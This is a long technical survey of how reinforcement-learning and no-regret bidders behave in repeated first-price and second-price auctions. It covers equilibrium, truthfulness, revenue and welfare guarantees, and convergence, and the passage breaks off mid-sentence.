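# Auction strategies learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning: what is guaranteed about equilibrium and incentive compatibility

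## Auctions, equilibrium and bidders that learn

An auction uses bids to choose a winner and set a price. Governments auction radio spectrum, and search engines auction advertising space in the moment before a page loads. Software places bids in many of these markets, and some of it learns by trying different bids, recording what they earn and shifting towards the ones that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several such programs learning at the same time, each of them part of the others' environment. Classical auction theory instead assumes bidders who understand the game completely and play it once. The question is how much of that theory holds when the bidders are learning.

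### Two pricing rules and one example

The simplest setting is a sealed-bid auction with private values. A seller has one item. Each bidder knows what the item is worth to it (its value) but not the other bidders' values, and all of them bid without seeing the other bids. The highest bid wins. The winner's payoff is its value minus the price, and losers pay nothing and have a payoff of zero.

The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, while the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey proposed the second-price rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) as a sealed-bid version of the ascending auction, where the price stops rising roughly when the runner-up drops out.

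Under the second-price rule, no bidder can do better than to bid its value. Take a bidder with value x, and let m be the highest bid among its rivals. The bidder wins and pays m if it bids above m, and loses if it bids below m, so its bid affects whether it wins but not the price. Winning is worth x − m, so the bidder wants to win when m is below x and to lose when m is above x. Bidding x achieves both. This holds for every m, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the rivals do. Vickrey added the condition that bidders do not collude, which matters a good deal for learning software.

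The first-price auction has no dominant strategy. A bidder that bids its full value earns zero when it wins, so it should bid less, but how much less depends on how the others bid. Economists therefore use the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding rules, one per bidder, in which no bidder can earn more on average by changing its rule alone. The average is taken over the others' unknown values, so bidders must know the distribution of those values.

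The standard example has two bidders, whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Suppose bidder 2 bids half its value. Bidder 1, with value x, considers a bid b of at most 1/2. It wins when bidder 2's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b, so its expected payoff is

(x − b) · 2b = 2xb − 2b².

The derivative with respect to b is 2x − 4b, which is zero at b = x/2. Bidding above 1/2 is never worthwhile, since 1/2 already wins for certain. So bidding half one's value is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, and the pair of rules is an equilibrium. In Vickrey's general version, N bidders with uniform values each bid (N − 1)/N times their value, so they shade their bids less as N grows.

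The seller earns 1/3 on average in both auctions. Of two uniform draws, the higher averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. The seller receives half of the higher value in the first-price auction, and the lower value in the second-price auction with truthful bids. Levin works through this same example in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem* and finds that a bidder with value x also expects the same profit under both rules, x²/2. The price varies more under the second-price rule. By Vickrey's formula, its variance is four times as large with two bidders.

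People do not reliably find the equilibrium bid. In *Mechanism Design and Approximation*, Hartline (2013) reports a classroom experiment in which 21 students received values between 0 and 4 and bid in two-bidder first-price auctions for real money. They tended to bid more than the equilibrium bid of half their value, although a few of them already knew the theory.

The two formats also differ in their number of equilibria, which is a disadvantage of the second-price auction when bidders learn. With independent values from one continuous distribution, the first-price auction has exactly one Bayes-Nash equilibrium, as Hartline (2016) proves in a later draft of the same textbook. The second-price auction has others besides the truthful one. In one example, one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, whatever their values. The winner pays nothing, the loser would have to pay 1 to win,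 and neither can gain by changing. The seller earns nothing, and the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. Hartline sets such equilibria aside on the ground that bidders with a dominant strategy will use it. That is reasonable for people who have thought about the rules, but a program that learns only from its own past payoffs may have no reason to leave such an equilibrium, because every bid below 1 earns it zero against a rival who bids 1.

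### Truthful auctions

An auction is incentive compatible, or truthful, if no bidder can gain by reporting a value other than its true one. In a dominant-strategy incentive compatible auction, such as the second-price auction, reporting truthfully is best whatever the other bidders do. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker condition. It requires only that truthful reporting be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, so that it is best on average if the other bidders also report truthfully. The first-price auction is not incentive compatible in either sense.

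Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out which auctions are truthful. The result, now called Myerson's lemma, has two conditions. Raising a report must never lower the bidder's chance of winning. And once the seller has settled who wins in each case, the payments follow. If q(z) is the probability of winning with a report of z, and a report of zero costs nothing, a bidder who reports x must pay

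p(x) = x·q(x) − ∫₀ˣ q(z) dz.

Under the payment formula, a bidder pays for each small increase in its chance of winning at a price equal to the report where that increase occurs. A bidder who overstates its value therefore buys extra chances at prices above that value, while one who understates it passes up chances priced below it. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) show the payment as the area to the left of the allocation curve. In a second-price auction, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid m, so a winner who reports x pays x − (x − m) = m, the second-highest bid.

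The same formula, averaged over the rivals' values, holds in any Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent values. The two revenues agree in the uniform example because the bidder with the higher value wins under both pricing rules, so q(x) = x and the expected payment is x² − x²/2 = x²/2 in both.

A seller can still earn more than 1/3 in expectation by changing who wins. Myerson showed that the revenue-maximizing auction for uniform values is a second-price auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item, set at half the highest possible value. With two bidders and values on [0,1], a reserve of 1/2 raises expected revenue to 5/12, but the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. This maximum over truthful auctions is the usual benchmark for whether a seller has taken advantage of its bidders.

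Designers care about truthful auctions, even though many real auctions are not truthful, because of the revelation principle, which says that for any auction with a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, some truthful auction yields the same outcome. In that truthful auction, the auctioneer asks bidders for their values, works out what each would have bid in equilibrium, and runs the original auction on those bids. In the example, the auctioneer halves every report and holds a first-price auction. If a bidder could gain by lying about its value, it could also have gained in the original auction by bidding as though it had a different value, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is optimal only in the Bayesian sense, meaning on average over the rivals' possible values when the rivals also report truthfully. Against a rival who always reports 0.2, a bidder with value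 0.8 does better to report 0.21.

### What a learning bidder does

A learning bidder has a policy, a rule that maps its current value, and perhaps the history of past rounds, to a bid or a set of probabilities over bids. Its reward in each round is its payoff in that auction, which it uses to revise the policy. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, describes a typical model. In every round, each bidder commits to a rule from values to bids, the seller chooses the auction format, and the bidders draw new values from fixed distributions. Afterwards, everyone sees the bids and the format. In other models, a bidder may see only whether it won and what it paid, or may keep the same value throughout.

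Learning to bid is harder when the rivals are learning too. Suppose, in the uniform example under first-price rules, that the rival currently bids a quarter of its value. A learner with value 0.9 never needs to bid more than 0.25, which always wins and earns 0.65. Then the rival learns to bid half its value. The bid of 0.25 now wins only half the time and earns 0.325 on average, while 0.45 would earn 0.405. The learner's records are accurate about how the rival used to bid, but the rival has changed, and when the learner adjusts, the rival's records become outdated too. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such processes may never settle. They can cycle, become chaotic or end in different places depending on where they began.

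Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and bid, estimating the total reward that will follow. After each round, the algorithm moves the entry for the bid it just made part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation. It usually makes the bid with the highest entry and occasionally tries a random one. If the situation includes rivals' recent bids, a Q-learner that counts future rewards can learn to respond to a rival's last bid, which makes collusion possible. The textbook proof that the entries converge assumes that the process generating the rewards does not change, but it does change when rivals are also learning.

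Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without the table. The policy has parameters, which may be the weights of a neural network or the probability of each bid on a grid. The algorithm estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected payoff, then takes a small step in the direction that raises it. A bidder that learns this way is called a gradient learner. The learning rate, which sets the size of the step, can affect whether play converges. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) trained policy-gradient bidders against each other in a model of takeover auctions. A large learning rate sent play into a repeating cycle, and a smaller one restored convergence.

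A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the learner's average regret goes to zero over many rounds. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned with the best single fixed bid in hindsight (or, when values change from round to round, the best fixed rule from values to bids). The best-known example, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight, scales up the weights of bids that would have earned well, and bids at random in proportion to the weights. With K possible bids, its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √(T log K). The guarantee holds however the rivals behave, but it covers only the learner's own earnings and does not by itself ensure that the bidders reach a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Some gradient learners are also no-regret.

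A program can bid repeatedly without learning from the history of play. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), language models bid in 15 rounds of first-price and second-price auctions. In the first-price auctions, their average scaled distance from the optimal bid barely changed, from 0.2523 over the first five rounds to 0.2524 over the last five. The simulation used GPT-4o, an old model, so the result is poor evidence about current models.

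### Solving an auction and describing a market

Researchers run these algorithms for two purposes, and a convergence result means something different for each. One purpose is to solve an auction offline. The equilibria of complicated formats are too hard to derive by hand, so researchers train simulated bidders against each other and examine the resulting strategies. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for spectrum auctions, whose rulebooks can exceed 50 pages and which a country may hold only once every few years. They wanted to know how a rule change would affect a clock auction, where prices rise in steps and bidders state how much they still want. They did not expect companies to let bots bid in such auctions, since "nobody is going to bet a Fortune 500 company's future" on one.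 The trained bidders changed their behaviour under the new rule, and a designer who had simulated simple short-sighted bidders instead would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

A solver only has to reach an equilibrium, and how it gets there doesn't matter. The researcher can therefore shrink the learning rate, average over past play, restart from elsewhere, and finally test how much any bidder could gain by deviating. The solver may still find one equilibrium and miss the rest. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses a form of fictitious play that starts with every bidder bidding its true value and repeatedly blends the current bids with best replies to them. This mostly lowers bids from the starting point, so it may miss equilibria that lie in other directions. The method has no general convergence guarantee in first-price auctions, though it has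 worked across many of them in numerical tests.

The other purpose is to describe live bidders. Here the whole course of learning matters, because every round moves real money and nobody can restart the market with a better step size. Bidders also pick their own algorithms, so the rules they actually use have to converge when run against each other, and soon enough to matter. The main field evidence that learning is a fair description comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Zhao reports that Nekipelov and colleagues found in 2015 that bidders' behaviour there was largely consistent with no-regret learning. This finding may not identify which algorithm a bidder runs, since very different algorithms have low regret.

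### Four claims that do not imply one another

Much confusion about learning in auctions comes from treating these statements as versions of a single idea:

1. The auction format is truthful: in a single auction, no bidder gains by bidding something other than its value.
2. Learning bidders converge: their bids approach an equilibrium as the rounds go by.
3. Users should tell their own agents the truth: someone who delegates bidding to a learning agent does best to enter the real value.
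4. The seller cannot exploit the learning rule: a seller who knows how the bidders learn earns on average no more than the optimal truthful auction yields.

In a truthful auction, bidding one's true value is optimal, but a learning agent may not discover this. In a second-price auction against a rival who bids 0.3, for example, a bidder with value 0.8 earns 0.5 from every bid above 0.3, so it can't learn from experience to prefer 0.8 to 0.4. Truthfulness in a single auction also doesn't determine what a user should enter into an agent that learns over many auctions, because the entry affects everything the agent later learns and, through its bids, what rival agents learn. Even if the current rules are truthful, the seller can change them between rounds.

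Convergence does not show that an auction format is truthful either, since learners in the uniform first-price example settle on bidding half their value. The agents also converge based on the values users enter, so a user might gain by entering a false value that leads the agents to an outcome better for that user. Convergence usually assumes fixed rules too. Zhao recounts a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller who varies the format from round to round can extract the full value of a bidder that uses multiplicative weights, leaving it no profit. In repeated first-price auctions, the seller can earn more than Myerson's optimum just by varying the reserve price.

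Reporting one's true value to a bidding agent can be optimal even when the auction format is not truthful. If each agent simply bids half the value it receives in a first-price auction, truthful reports are an equilibrium in the uniform example, by the revelation principle. That reasoning fails for learning agents because their bids depend on each other's history and follow no fixed formula. A user who is being exploited may also have no reason to lie, since the agent may earn nothing whatever value the user reports. Truthful reporting does not require bids to settle, because the user cares about total earnings, which truthful reports could maximise even while the bids keep cycling.

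Finally, protection from the seller can exist without the other three. Zhao proves that bidders can adapt any no-regret algorithm so that the seller's long-run average revenue is at most Myerson's optimum. The seller may change the format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. First-price auctions meet these conditions, so the format need not be truthful. If the rules keep changing, there may be no single equilibrium for the bids to approach. The limit on revenue also doesn't rule out one user gaining at another's expense by entering a false value.

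## What low regret guarantees

A no-regret algorithm makes a guarantee about one bidder's earnings. When every bidder runs such an algorithm, the guarantees together restrict how often each combination of bids can occur, and many proofs about learning in auctions start from that restriction. The restriction is weak enough that two bidders can both have no regret while the seller receives less than half of what the item is worth to either of them.

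### External and swap regret

Suppose the same bidders meet in T rounds and their values stay fixed. Let bᵢ(t) be bidder i's bid in round t, b₋ᵢ(t) the bids of its rivals, and uᵢ its payoff. The bidder's external regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max over b′ of Σₜ [ uᵢ(b′, b₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(bᵢ(t), b₋ᵢ(t)) ],

and for a no-regret learner Rᵢ(T)/T goes to zero or below as T grows. The comparison with the fixed bid b′ leaves the rivals' bids as they were. Real rivals might have reacted to a different bid, so regret does not measure what the bidder would have gained by actually behaving differently.

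Swap regret compares the bidder with a richer set of alternatives. Let δ be a rule that names a replacement for every possible bid, for example "replace 0.3 with 0.4 and keep every other bid". Then

Sᵢ(T) = max over δ of Σₜ [ uᵢ(δ(bᵢ(t)), b₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(bᵢ(t), b₋ᵢ(t)) ].

One possible δ replaces every bid with the same b′, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

Algorithms with low swap regret exist, but they are cumbersome. The usual construction, due to Blum and Mansour, runs a separate no-regret learner for each possible bid and in every round solves for bid probabilities consistent with all of them. With k possible bids, its total swap regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √(kT), compared with √(T log k) for the external regret of multiplicative weights. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) describes such algorithms as often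 too intricate, which is a reason to doubt that many real bidders use them.

### From regret to equilibrium

Getting from regret to equilibrium is mostly bookkeeping. Count how often each combination of bids occurs in the T rounds, and call the resulting distribution σ. A bidder's average payoff over the rounds is its expected payoff under σ, so

Rᵢ(T)/T = max over b′ of E_σ[ uᵢ(b′, b₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ].

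If every bidder's average regret is at most ε, then no bidder can gain more than ε under σ by committing to one fixed bid. When ε = 0, σ is by definition a coarse correlated equilibrium, and as the regrets go to zero, σ approaches the set of such equilibria. By the same calculation with δ(bᵢ) in place of b′, the play of no-swap-regret bidders approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, explain the two conditions by imagining a coordinator who draws a combination of bids from σ and tells each bidder its own bid. In a correlated equilibrium, a bidder has no reason to disobey after hearing its bid. In a coarse equilibrium, a bidder who must commit beforehand has no reason to choose one fixed bid over always obeying. A repeated auction has no coordinator, but the algorithms all respond to the same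 history, which is enough to correlate their bids.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the bids are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Low external regret therefore allows the largest of these three sets of outcomes. Play also doesn't have to settle on one outcome in that set. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated two equal bidders who used multiplicative weights to compete for two advertising slots, and the bids kept changing throughout the run.

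### Four bids and no regret

Kolumbus and Nisan also give a small example of how bad a coarse correlated equilibrium can be for the seller. Two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1. They always make the same bid, and over time they use four bids equally often: 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each wins half of the ties, so each earns on average

½ · (1 + 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.27)/4 ≈ 0.271.

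We can check that neither bidder has any regret by supposing that one switches to a single fixed bid while its rival bids as before. The only bids worth considering are those just above one of the four.

| Fixed bid just above | Share of rounds won | Profit per win | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 75% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 100% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

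None of them reaches 0.271. A low fixed bid loses the expensive rounds, and a high one overpays in the cheap rounds. The seller collects (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4 ≈ 0.46 per round, although one would expect competition between two bidders with value 1 to push the price close to 1.

A bidder that adds 0.01 to each of its bids wins every round and earns about 0.53, nearly twice as much. Its swap regret is therefore high, so the four-bid distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium but far from a correlated equilibrium.

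Some no-regret bidders could end up there. Kolumbus and Nisan describe two agents that each follow a fixed schedule of bids as long as the other does, and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm after any departure. Each has no regret against any opponent, and when they play each other they follow the schedule. The same construction works for every coarse correlated equilibrium, so low external regret alone cannot guarantee a better revenue bound. Agents built this way are close to having an agreement, though, and we can infer little from them about ordinary algorithms. Mean-based learners, for instance, cannot settle on such an outcome.

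The worst case is lower than 0.46. Feldman and colleagues let both bidders make the same random bid, whose probability of being at most p is

F(p) = 1/(e(1 − p)) for p between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

A fixed bid of p then wins with probability F(p) and earns (1 − p)F(p) = 1/e whatever p is. Each bidder also earns 1/e by following the distribution, so it has no regret. Together the bidders take 2/e of the item's value of 1, which leaves the seller with 1 − 2/e, about 0.26. In every coarse correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction, the seller's revenue is at least 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value, for any number of bidders and any values.

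Worst-case revenue rises quickly with the number of bidders. When n bidders have equal values, it is a fraction 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ of that value, or about 59% with three bidders, 80% with four and 91% with five. Intuitively, the n bidders must share whatever the seller loses, so one of them gets a small share and would rather deviate. Revenue also approaches the second-highest value when the highest value is far larger.

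### Why correlated equilibria pay the seller

Feldman and colleagues prove that in a correlated equilibrium, the winning bid is never below the second-highest value v₂, and only a bidder with the highest value wins. If the winning bid were sometimes lower, the lowest price at which the item ever sells, p\*, would be below v₂. Two bidders have values of at least v₂, and one of them wins at most half of the rounds in which the price is just above p\*. That bidder could raise its bid slightly whenever its recommended bid is this low, and leave its other bids unchanged. It would then win all of these rounds while paying almost nothing extra per win. No such profitable change can exist in equilibrium, so p\* cannot be below v₂.

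The argument needs a deviation that changes only low bids. External regret covers only deviations to a single fixed bid, which replaces the high bids as well.

This is a statement about exact equilibria, which learners reach only in the limit. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, ask how long the seller has to wait. In their model the bids are multiples of 1/k and nobody bids above its value. If no bidder can gain more than ε by swapping bids, expected revenue is at least

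v₂ − 3/k − O(εk²).

Extending the earlier arguments to approximate equilibria would have given an error term that grows faster than any fixed power of k.

The proof uses linear programming. Among all distributions in which no swap gains more than ε, find the one with the lowest revenue. That is a linear program, and duality gives a way to bound its minimum without solving it: choose a non-negative weight for each swap, then check one inequality for every combination of bids. Ipsen and Skoulakis give weight 1 to every upward swap by either of the two highest-value bidders, provided the new bid is at most v₂ − 2/k, and weight 0 to all other swaps. The inequality is then

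price + total gain from the weighted swaps ≥ v₂ − 3/k.

Suppose bids move in steps of 0.1 and two bidders each have value 1, with one bidding 0.5 and the other 0. The allowed swaps go up to 0.8. The winner would lose 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 by moving up to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, for a total of 0.6. The loser would gain 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 from the same bids and 0.25 from tying at 0.5, for a total of 1.15. The net gain is 0.55, and adding the price of 0.5 gives 1.05, which is above the required 0.7. In general, when the price is below the required amount, the loser's possible gains exceed the winner's possible losses by enough to cover the difference. The inequality therefore also holds on average over the whole distribution, where each swap gains at most ε. There are on the order of k² swaps, so their total gain is at most of order εk², and average revenue must make up the rest of the required amount.

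With swap regret of order √(kT), the bound implies about k⁵/ε² rounds are enough to bring average revenue within order 1/k + ε of v₂. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this is ten million rounds for ten bid levels and ε = 0.1, or under three hours for an auction that repeats every millisecond. For a hundred bid levels and the same ε, it is a trillion rounds, or about 32 years. If all the bidders use certain specialised algorithms, the number falls to roughly k²n/ε for n bidders.

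The true waiting time is probably much shorter. In simulations with Blum and Mansour's algorithm and k = 10, average revenue passed v₂ − 0.1 far sooner than the theory guarantees. Finer grids eventually gave more revenue but took longer to reach it. The worst approximate equilibrium Ipsen and Skoulakis could construct loses only about 1/k + ε, and they conjecture that this is the correct rate.

### Values that change from round to round

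When bidders draw a new private value in each round, a learner should have no regret at each of its possible values separately. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, reduce this to the fixed-value case by treating every possible value of every bidder as a player of its own. In each round chance picks one player from each bidder's population, and those players meet in the auction. A Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over bidding rules s such that, for every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every fixed bid b′,

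E[ uᵢ(s(v)) | vᵢ ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(b′, s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ)) | vᵢ ].

Hartline and colleagues prove that no-regret play approaches the set of these equilibria with probability one. A learner only needs to observe its own payoffs and does not have to know how its rivals' values are distributed.

How much low regret reveals about bids depends on the size of the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. This set always contains the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If it contains nothing else, every no-regret algorithm must converge to that equilibrium on average. In *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) prove that this happens in the first-price auction if bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution F and F is strictly concave, meaning that higher values are always less likely than lower ones.

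Concavity matters because of rounds in which both bidders bid zero. Each bidder then has an even chance of getting the item free, which is worth v/2 to a bidder with value v. Suppose these rounds are rare and the bidders otherwise make their equilibrium bid β(v). The natural fixed-bid deviation is to bid β(v) in every round, because this changes nothing in the ordinary rounds. In the zero-bid rounds, the deviating bidder wins for certain and earns v − β(v). With uniform values, β(v) = v/2, so the deviation earns the same as bidding zero. If F is strictly concave, rivals tend to have lower values, so β(v) is below v/2 and the deviation earns more. If F is strictly convex, β(v) is above v/2 and the deviation earns less.

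For F(v) = v², the equilibrium bid is 2v/3, so a bidder that sticks to it earns v/3 in the zero-bid rounds instead of v/2. Ahunbay and Bichler use this to construct a second equilibrium. With probability 0.999 both bidders use the normal rule, and with probability 0.001 both switch to a rule under which anyone with a value above about 0.22 bids zero. This departure is tiny, but another of their examples has a larger one. Two bidders each have a value of 1 or 1.2 with equal probability, and both make the same random bid whatever their values are. The average price is about 0.55, although both bidders always value the item at 1 or more. A bidder with value 1 earns about 0.224 and could get no more than 0.16 from any fixed bid. This gap is large enough that the example still works when the two values become narrow ranges in a continuous distribution.

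The theorem does not cover uniform values, which lie on the boundary of its condition, but numerical results suggest that they cause no problems. Ahunbay and Bichler computed upper bounds on how far average bids in a two-bidder coarse equilibrium can be from the Bayes-Nash bids, using grids of up to 21 values. For concave distributions, including the uniform one, these bounds shrank as the grid became finer. In the worst equilibrium for one uniform case with 21 values, both bidders bid zero with probability 1/43 and half their value otherwise. For clearly non-concave distributions, such as a narrow bell curve centred above zero, the bounds did not shrink towards zero. This is a problem for applications because bell-shaped distributions are a common assumption, unlike concave ones.

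In the all-pay auction, by contrast, every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. The equilibrium is unique under mild conditions on F, and the distance shrank for every distribution that Ahunbay and Bichler tried. Equilibrium bids are lower when losers also pay, so using one to outbid a rival who bids zero costs little. With F(v) = v² and a value of 0.5, the all-pay equilibrium bid is about 0.08. Against a rival who bids zero, it earns 0.42, well above the 0.25 expected from tying at zero. The first-price equilibrium bid of 0.33 would earn only 0.17.

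Both uniqueness theorems cover only distributions in which all bidders use the same rule at the same moment and a higher value never leads to a lower bid. A program that trains against copies of itself satisfies the first condition, but separate programs run by two companies generally do not. If bidding rules had to be strictly increasing, so that no two values led to the same bid, the first-price equilibrium would be unique for any F, but Ahunbay and Bichler know of no algorithm that imposes this restriction.

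Here too, learners with stronger regret guarantees have a smaller set of possible outcomes. In Ahunbay and Bichler's calculations, Bayesian correlated equilibria of the first-price auction approached the Bayes-Nash equilibrium as the grid became finer, whatever the distribution. In Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments with no-swap-regret bidders whose values were 0 or 1 with equal probability, revenue approached the expected second-highest value, although their proof does not cover this case. Bürgermeister and colleagues define a set of equilibria suited to gradient learners, which lies between the sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

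### Welfare without convergence

An auction that raises little revenue may still give the item to the bidder who values it most. Economists measure this by welfare. In a single-item auction, welfare is the winner's value, which equals the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue. In the four-bid example, welfare is as high as possible because both bidders value the item equally and one of them always gets it.

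Low external regret guarantees at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible welfare in a first-price auction, whether or not the bids ever settle. One deviation is enough to prove it when values are fixed. Let v be the highest value, and let its owner consider a random bid b with density 1/(v − b) between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v. If the highest rival bid is p, this random bid earns at least

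∫ (v − b) · 1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. A random bid is only a mixture of fixed bids, so a no-regret bidder must on average earn at least this much, up to a vanishing error. The price is at least p. Adding the seller's revenue to the bidder's payoff therefore cancels p and leaves (1 − 1/e)v. The other bidders cannot reduce the total, because each could earn zero by bidding zero.

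Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, turn this kind of argument into a general test called smoothness. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if the bidders have deviations, chosen without looking at the current bids, whose payoffs total at least λ times the best possible welfare minus μ times the revenue. No-regret play then achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the best possible welfare. The first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth and the all-pay auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, so they guarantee about 63% and 50% respectively. The first-price bound also holds when bidders bid in many such auctions at once, as long as the items are not worth more together than separately. A truthful format offers less protection there, because a collection of truthful auctions need not be truthful as a whole.

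Hartline and colleagues prove that the same bounds hold when values are random and independent. This is useful when bidders' values follow different distributions, because the welfare bound applies without finding the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is then usually too complicated to write down.

The 63% guarantee is tight, since Feldman and colleagues report a coarse equilibrium with fixed values that is this inefficient. In that equilibrium, though, one bidder sometimes bids more than the item is worth to it. If nobody overbids, the guarantee rises to about 81%, which is also tight. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022) gives a guarantee of about 86% for Bayes-Nash equilibria, but this does not extend to learners that have only low external regret. The second-price auction has no guarantee of this type unless overbidding is ruled out, because in the equilibrium where one bidder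 always bids 1 and the other 0, the item can go to the bidder who values it less every time.

Some auctions pass only a weaker form of the smoothness test, in which a bidder's deviation may depend on the bid it was about to make. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) points out that the result of Hartline and colleagues does not cover these auctions. The difference between external and swap regret matters here too, because external regret compares a bidder's play only with fixed bids, which cannot imitate such a deviation.

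Welfare needs a different measure when bidders have budgets, because a bidder who values advertising at 100 but has only 10 to spend cannot pay enough to show that value. Liquid welfare therefore counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. Syrgkanis and Tardos extend their bounds for simultaneous auctions to a benchmark of this kind. Gaitonde and colleagues study bidders that pace their spending by adjusting their bids over time so that the budget lasts. Ahunbay and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that learning bidders in advertising auctions can secure a constant fraction of the best liquid welfare without converging to an equilibrium.

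### No learning rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game

No comparable guarantee exists for Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not the other players' payoff functions. Bidding algorithms are normally uncoupled, because a bidder does not know what the item is worth to its rivals. Milionis and colleagues later showed that in some games every learning dynamic, coupled or not, has a starting point from which it fails to reach a Nash equilibrium.

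Computation is a separate obstacle. Hartline and colleagues point out that finding a Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm exists. If so, we should not expect players with ordinary computing power to find an equilibrium by learning.

None of this rules out convergence in a particular auction. In the standard first-price auction with independent values from one distribution, approximate equilibria can be computed efficiently, as Ahunbay and Bichler note, so the hardness results do not apply. But convergence proofs usually rely on one of two properties. The first is a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. The second is monotonicity of the players' payoff gradients, which roughly means that the gradients pull play towards equilibrium from every direction. According to Ahunbay and colleagues,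 various standard models of the first-price auction have neither property, so a proof has to use the details of the learning algorithm.

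## Convergence when bidders' values are fixed

The learning algorithm matters even in the simplest repeated first-price auction, where the same bidders meet in every round and their values never change. Some advertising markets are roughly like this. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a few large travel sites that repeatedly compete for the same "hotel booking" slot. In the paper's model, values are whole numbers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … and bidder i can bid 0, 1, …, vᵢ − 1. A random draw settles ties.

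### The second-price outcome

In an example with two bidders, one has a value of 10, and the other has a value of 7 and can bid at most 6. Against a bid of 6, the higher-value bidder earns 3 by bidding 7, but only (10 − 6)/2 = 2 on average by matching it. The bids 7 and 6 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which the higher-value bidder wins and pays 7, the second-highest value. We call this the second-price outcome because a second-price auction with truthful bids would also produce it.

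When the highest values are equal, the grid of bids can allow several equilibria with slightly different bids. If two bidders both value the item at 10, both bidding 9 is an equilibrium, and so is both bidding 8. At 8 each earns 1 on average, and raising the bid to 9 would also earn 1. Adding a third bidder with value 10 removes the lower equilibrium, because a three-way tie at 8 earns each bidder only 2/3 on average, while raising the bid to 9 would still earn 1.

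A seller mainly wants the average price to approach v₂, but Deng and colleagues use two stronger forms of convergence. Time-average convergence requires the share of rounds in which the bids form a Nash equilibrium to approach 1. Last-iterate convergence requires each bidder's current bid probabilities to approach an equilibrium. The average price can approach v₂ even when both of these fail.

### How mean-based learners discard low bids

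A mean-based learner rarely uses a bid with a clearly worse record than another bid. To make this exact, let αₜ(b) be the average payoff that bid b would have earned over the first t rounds against the rivals' actual bids, and let V be an upper bound on the values. The algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence γₜ that decreases to zero such that, for any bid b,

if αₜ₋₁(b′) − αₜ₋₁(b) > Vγₜ for some other bid b′, then the probability of bidding b in round t is at most γₜ.

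Multiplicative weights is mean-based if its learning rate shrinks suitably and it weighs all past rounds equally. The ε-greedy algorithm, which usually makes the bid with the best record and sometimes a random one, is mean-based if the random bids become rarer over time. Follow the leader, which always makes the bid with the best record, is also mean-based, but it does not guarantee low regret. With two bidders it is the same as fictitious play, in which each bidder gives its best reply to the frequencies of its rival's past bids. Online gradient ascent guarantees low regret but is not mean-based.

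In a first-price auction, mean-based bidders discard low bids one at a time. Suppose two bidders have the same value v, and one of them has made each bid b in a fraction P(b) of past rounds. If the lower bids have already disappeared, the other bidder's records for k and k + 1 are

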